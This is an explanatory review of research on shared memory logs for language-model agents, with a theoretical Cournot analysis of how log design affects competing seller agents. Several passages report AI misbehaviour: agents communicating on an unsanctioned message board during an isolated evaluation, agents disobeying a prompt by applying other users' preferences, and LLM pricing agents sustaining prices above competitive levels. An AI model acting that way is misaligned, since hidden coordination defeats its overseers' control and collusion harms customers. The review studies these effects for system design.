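A log that keeps everything soon fills with near-duplicates. In ShareMem, each agent first revises its own notes, and a language model then decides whether to add, replace or remove shared entries. In three tests on coding tasks, the shared memory ended with 40, 17 and 1 entries. A version that could only add entries accumulated more than 460 and scored lower in each test.

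MemCo requires evidence from several tasks before it shares a procedure. If a procedure has n⁺ results in its favour and n⁻ against it, for a total of s, its score is

(n⁺ + z²/2 − z × √(n⁺n⁻/s + z²/4)) / (s + z²), with z = 1.645.

The score is a cautious estimate of how often a procedure works, and is lower when there is less evidence. A procedure that has worked in its only attempt scores 0.27, below the 0.35 required to enter the shared memory, while one that has worked in both of two attempts scores 0.425 and is added. Replacing this score with the simple success rate enlarged the shared memory from 426 to 736 entries and lowered accuracy by one to two percentage points.

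XferAgent keeps scoring a note after it has entered the log. Each time an agent receives the note in its prompt, the system records how well the agent did on that task. It then combines the agent's own results with those of other agents:

score = (sum of own results + κ × other agents' average) / (number of own uses + κ)

The constant κ sets how much weight other agents' results receive. Suppose κ is 5 and other agents succeeded 60% of the time with a note. An agent that has never used the note gives it a score of 0.6. If the agent then uses it five times and succeeds once, the score falls to (1 + 3)/10 = 0.4. The agent therefore starts with social learning and relies more on its own experience as it gains more of it.

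When an agent begins a task, all four systems give it only a few entries. ShareMem supplies up to five, preferring those from the same website or type of task. MemCollab uses the three most similar problems from the same category, and only comparisons that involved the agent's own model. MemCo retrieves up to five local and five shared entries that suit the agent's goal and progress, and removes those that conflict with the agent's surroundings.

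### Gains from other agents' experience

Each study includes a version in which agents could use only their own experience, so we can estimate how much other agents' experience added.

| System | Task and model | Success with own experience only | Success with others' experience too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareMem | Steps on recorded websites, Qwen 3.6-27B | 43.1% | 47.2% |
| XferAgent | Research questions, GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.8% | 52.2% |
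| MemCo | Household tasks in unfamiliar layouts, Qwen3-32B | 89.6% | 97.9% |
| MemCollab | Mathematics and coding, Qwen2.5-7B | 67.5% | 71.6% |

ShareMem's advantage on coding tasks varied across four models, from 0.2 to 2.9 points. In MemCollab, a model got most of the improvement by comparing only its own attempts, which raised its average from 57.1% without memory to 67.5%.

XferAgent's results are less certain. Its agents answered 157 of 301 questions correctly, compared with 145 for agents without any memory. In a smaller test of 45 questions, accuracy varied by up to 11 points between settings that did not change which notes the agents read, so chance could account for part of the gain. Li and colleagues conclude that an agent's own notes contributed more than shared ones, but in their results, removing shared notes lowered accuracy by 5.3 points, while removing the agent's own notes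 lowered it by only 1.3.

### When borrowed experience hurts

Other agents' experience helps most when an agent lacks its own. Hu and colleagues varied how often agents had prior experience of the website they were using. ShareMem raised success by 4.1 points when agents had none. The gain fell to 1.3 points when about half the tasks involved a familiar website, and disappeared when nearly all did.

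Agents can also inherit one another's errors. In the same tests, ShareMem's entries originally came from human demonstrations. When agents' attempts replaced these demonstrations, success fell by 5.9 points with shared memory but only 1.5 points without it. That 4.4-point difference is about as large as the gain from sharing. Agents that could see other users' preferences also sometimes applied them to their own user, even though the prompt labelled whose preferences they were and told the agents not to do this.

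A weaker model may do worse with a stronger model's experience than with no memory at all. Chang and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, a memory containing only attempts by a model with more than four times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Its success rate on one set of coding problems fell from 42.7% without memory to 34.1%. Llama-3-8B's success rate on a mathematics test fell from 27.4% to 18.8%. Both models did better with MemCollab's comparisons, which filter out habits specific to one model, than they did without memory.

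Whether memory helps can depend on how a system selects entries. With GPT-5.6 Luna, all five rival memory systems that Li and colleagues tested did worse than using no memory. XferAgent lost its entire advantage when it stopped ranking notes by past results. Liao and colleagues found that putting five local and five shared entries into every prompt lowered accuracy by 11 to 16 points compared with MemCo's selection.

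None of these four studies involves competitors. Each agent works on its own website, question, household or problem, and loses nothing when another agent succeeds. Advice such as filling the kettle before heating it therefore works equally well however many agents follow it. Among competing sellers, though, advice to charge slightly less than one's rivals stops working when the rivals read it too.

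### Logs shared by rivals

*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) describes the closest thing to a shared log in a market. Two language-model agents set prices for competing products. During trading, each saw its own sales, costs and profits but only its rival's prices. After they had traded in several markets, another language model read both sellers' complete records and private notes, and wrote strategic guidance that both received in the next round of training. Tian forbade this model to pass secrets through the guidance.

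The sellers charged more than the Nash price even without this guidance. After three revisions, their prices were steadier and each seller's profit was significantly closer to its level under full collusion, but total profit did not change significantly. The guidance favoured keeping a stable discount to the rival's price and avoiding identical prices. It also worked in similar markets that had not been used to write it.

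Tian did not test guidance based on each seller's own records alone, so the experiment can't separate the effect of sharing records from the effect of repeatedly revising the guidance. The design may also favour collusion because both sellers always received the same guidance. The model that revised it had evidence of what happened when both sellers followed it, but not of whether one seller would have earned more by ignoring it.

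Sharing records can reduce cooperation in social dilemmas. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested seven models in repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Groups of two or three agents based on the same model played together, and every player could read everyone's past decisions. Longer recall weakened the agents' intention to cooperate.

Agents that learn from a log ranked by payoff can sustain cooperation, but perhaps only if the first agents cooperate enough. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, where new agents saw the most successful agents' strategies and scores, cooperation took hold in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first generation gave away an average of 50–54% of its resources in those three runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the two runs where cooperation failed. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

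### Four sellers with one log

The Cournot benchmarks let us predict how different uses of the same log would affect competition. Suppose four sellers in the example market, where the price is 100 minus total quantity and each unit costs 1, share one log. The predictions are inferences from theory and arithmetic, not experimental results. They assume that the sellers have equal costs, choose quantities at the same time, care only about the current round, and occasionally try other quantities independently.

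If all four produce the Nash quantity of 19.8, each earns 392. The table shows what the log would record if one of them produced a different quantity.

| Entry in the log | Before | One seller raises its quantity to 22 | One seller cuts its quantity to 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| That seller's profit | 392.0 | 387.2 | 388.8 |
| Each rival's profit | 392.0 | 348.5 | 427.7 |
| All four sellers' combined profit | 1,568.2 | 1,432.6 | 1,671.8 |
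| That seller's lead over its average rival | 0 | 38.7 | −38.9 |

Both changes lower the seller's own profit, but the cut raises combined profit and the increase widens the seller's lead over its rivals. The log is the same whichever of these measures the sellers use to judge the changes, so any difference in outcomes must come from how they use the log.

| How the sellers use the log | Expected quantity each | Price | Profit each |
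|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the best-paid direct rival | 24.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy the best-paid seller in the same role in other markets | 19.8 | 20.8 | 392 |
| Learn one shared policy from each seller's own profit | 19.8 | 20.8 | 392 |
| Learn from the sum of all four profits | 12.375 | 50.5 | 613 |
| Learn from own profit minus the average profit of direct rivals | 24.75 | 1 | 0 |

The two predictions for copying follow from Vega-Redondo's result and from the theory of copying peers in other markets. A single formula gives the other three. Suppose each seller tries to maximise its own profit minus w times the average profit of its three rivals. If it produces q and they produce r each, its score is

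(99 − q − 3r) × (q − w × r).

A slightly larger q changes this score at the rate 99 − 2q − 3r + w × r. Setting the rate to zero and letting all four sellers produce the same quantity gives

q = 99 / (5 − w).

A seller that maximizes only its own profit has w = 0 and produces 19.8. One that subtracts its rivals' average profit from its own has w = 1 and produces 24.75. One that maximizes the sum of all four profits adds three times its rivals' average to its own profit, so it has w = −3 and produces 12.375. Intermediate weights give intermediate quantities, such as 22 per seller when w = 0.5.

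### What would break each prediction

**Copying the best-paid rival.** This prediction assumes that sellers compare only the latest round's profits. If they also remember earlier rounds, Alós-Ferrer's result suggests they could settle anywhere from 19.8 to 24.75. A log that permanently ranks entries by the highest profit ever earned could do more damage. Suppose three sellers once produced the collusive quantity of 12.375 while the fourth produced its best response, 30.94, and earned 957. If all four later copied that entry, they would produce about 124 units in total, the price would fall to zero, and each would lose about 31.

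Language-model agents may not follow the rule either. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, the agents copied others 77% of the time, compared with 54% for people, so a lack of copying does not explain the weak link between copying and payoffs.

Copying a seller in the same role in another market works only if that market resembles the copier's own. A seller whose rivals produce 19.8 each would earn 268 instead of 392 if it copied the log entry that earned 957 against rivals that limited their output. The log would need to record what the rivals were doing so that sellers could compare results from similar markets.

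**A shared policy trained on own profit.** A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. The prediction of 19.8 holds if all four sellers use the same policy but experiment separately, so that training can measure the effect of one seller changing its quantity alone. If the policy always makes them move together, cutting output will appear profitable, because each seller's profit rises from 392 to 486 when all four go from 19.8 to 18. Training would then lead to the collusive quantity, although it used only each seller's own profit. Firms that follow win-continue, lose-reverse at the same time make the same mistake.

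Letting sellers respond to past rounds could also raise prices. *Learning Market Competition in Shared Spectrum* (2026) simulated two competing wireless providers that learned from their own rewards. They chose the lowest possible price, the Nash outcome, when they had no record of past rounds, but consistently learned to charge more when they had longer records.

When sellers learn from the sum of their profits, that sum determines how much they should produce together, 49.5 units, but not how they should divide it. A shared policy would tend to divide it equally, while separately trained sellers might not. Unequal costs create a larger problem, because maximising joint profit may require inefficient firms to shut down (*The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion*, 2025). If one of the four sellers had no unit cost, combined profit would be highest if that seller produced 50 units and the others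 produced nothing. Learning may also be slow, because each seller's reward depends on the other three sellers' experiments as well as its own.

**Learning from relative profit.** The expected quantity depends on whose profits go into the average. If the program subtracted the average profit of sellers in *other* markets, the expected quantity would be 19.8 again, because a seller can't lower that average by producing more. Subtracting the reward an agent expected before it acted, as Christianos and colleagues do, also leaves the prediction at 19.8, because producing more can't lower that expected reward either.

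### Questions for the design of a shared log

Designers of a shared log first have to decide whose results to include. In *CEO Arena* (2026), a simulated market for language-model agents that run companies, each agent keeps a private memory and can buy only delayed, imprecise reports on market conditions, so it has little opportunity to copy the most profitable rival. A log of direct rivals' results makes such copying possible, while a log from separate markets lets agents learn from similar sellers without rewarding harm to rivals.

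Competing firms may not want to contribute to a shared log. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) models firms that compete on the quality of their AI models and can lose customers by giving data to a rival. It proves that the firms can always share data in a way that leaves each of them better off than not sharing. One such contract gives all firms equal gains and is strategyproof, meaning that no firm can benefit by misrepresenting its position. These results cover the firms' gains and do not show whether a shared log would benefit buyers.

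Agents may also exchange information outside the log their designers gave them. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found in August that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board during a July 2026 evaluation in which they were meant to be isolated from one another.

A second decision is whether to show agents each other's profits. Agents who see only what others did can't copy the most profitable rival unless they can work out the profits themselves. Participants in Offerman's laboratory markets who saw only quantities sometimes colluded, so hiding profits doesn't guarantee competition.

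How a log's entries are ranked can matter as much as what they contain. In the four-seller market, averaging each quantity's profit over many rounds of independent experiments ranks 19.8 units highest, while comparing sellers within a single round ranks larger quantities higher. Keeping only successes, as some memory systems do, can also distort the ranking.

| Seller's quantity | Profit when rivals produce 54 | Profit when rivals produce 64.8 | Average of all rounds | Average of rounds with a profit above 392 |
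|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.8 | 499 | 285 | 392 | 499 |
| 22 | 506 | 268 | 387 | 506 |

Over all rounds, producing 19.8 earns more than producing 22. But if the log keeps only rounds with a profit above 392, 22 looks better, because the log omits the rounds in which producing more did the most harm. A filter that makes sense for household tasks can therefore lead sellers to produce more than the Nash quantity, even if they never compare themselves with a rival.

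Ranking by one measure can also change behaviour that the measure does not cover. For example, accuracy fell in the market where Pilgrim and colleagues charged only for text. The amount of text an agent wrote correlated strongly with its accuracy (0.82).

Finally, designers need to know whether agents affect one another's payoffs. They could test an entry by letting one agent follow it, and then letting all of them do so. In the four-seller market, the two changes from 19.8 would give these results:

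| Change | Effect on the only seller that makes it | Effect on each of its rivals | Effect on each seller if all make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise quantity to 22 | −5 | −44 | −150 |
| Cut quantity to 18 | −3 | +36 | +94 |

For a useful household procedure, the first and last effects would be positive and the middle one would be zero. If the middle effect is not zero, the log can't show how good an entry is unless it also records who else was following it. An entry that benefits every agent may still harm others. For example, if all four sellers cut their quantities to 18, the price their customers pay rises from 20.8 to 28.
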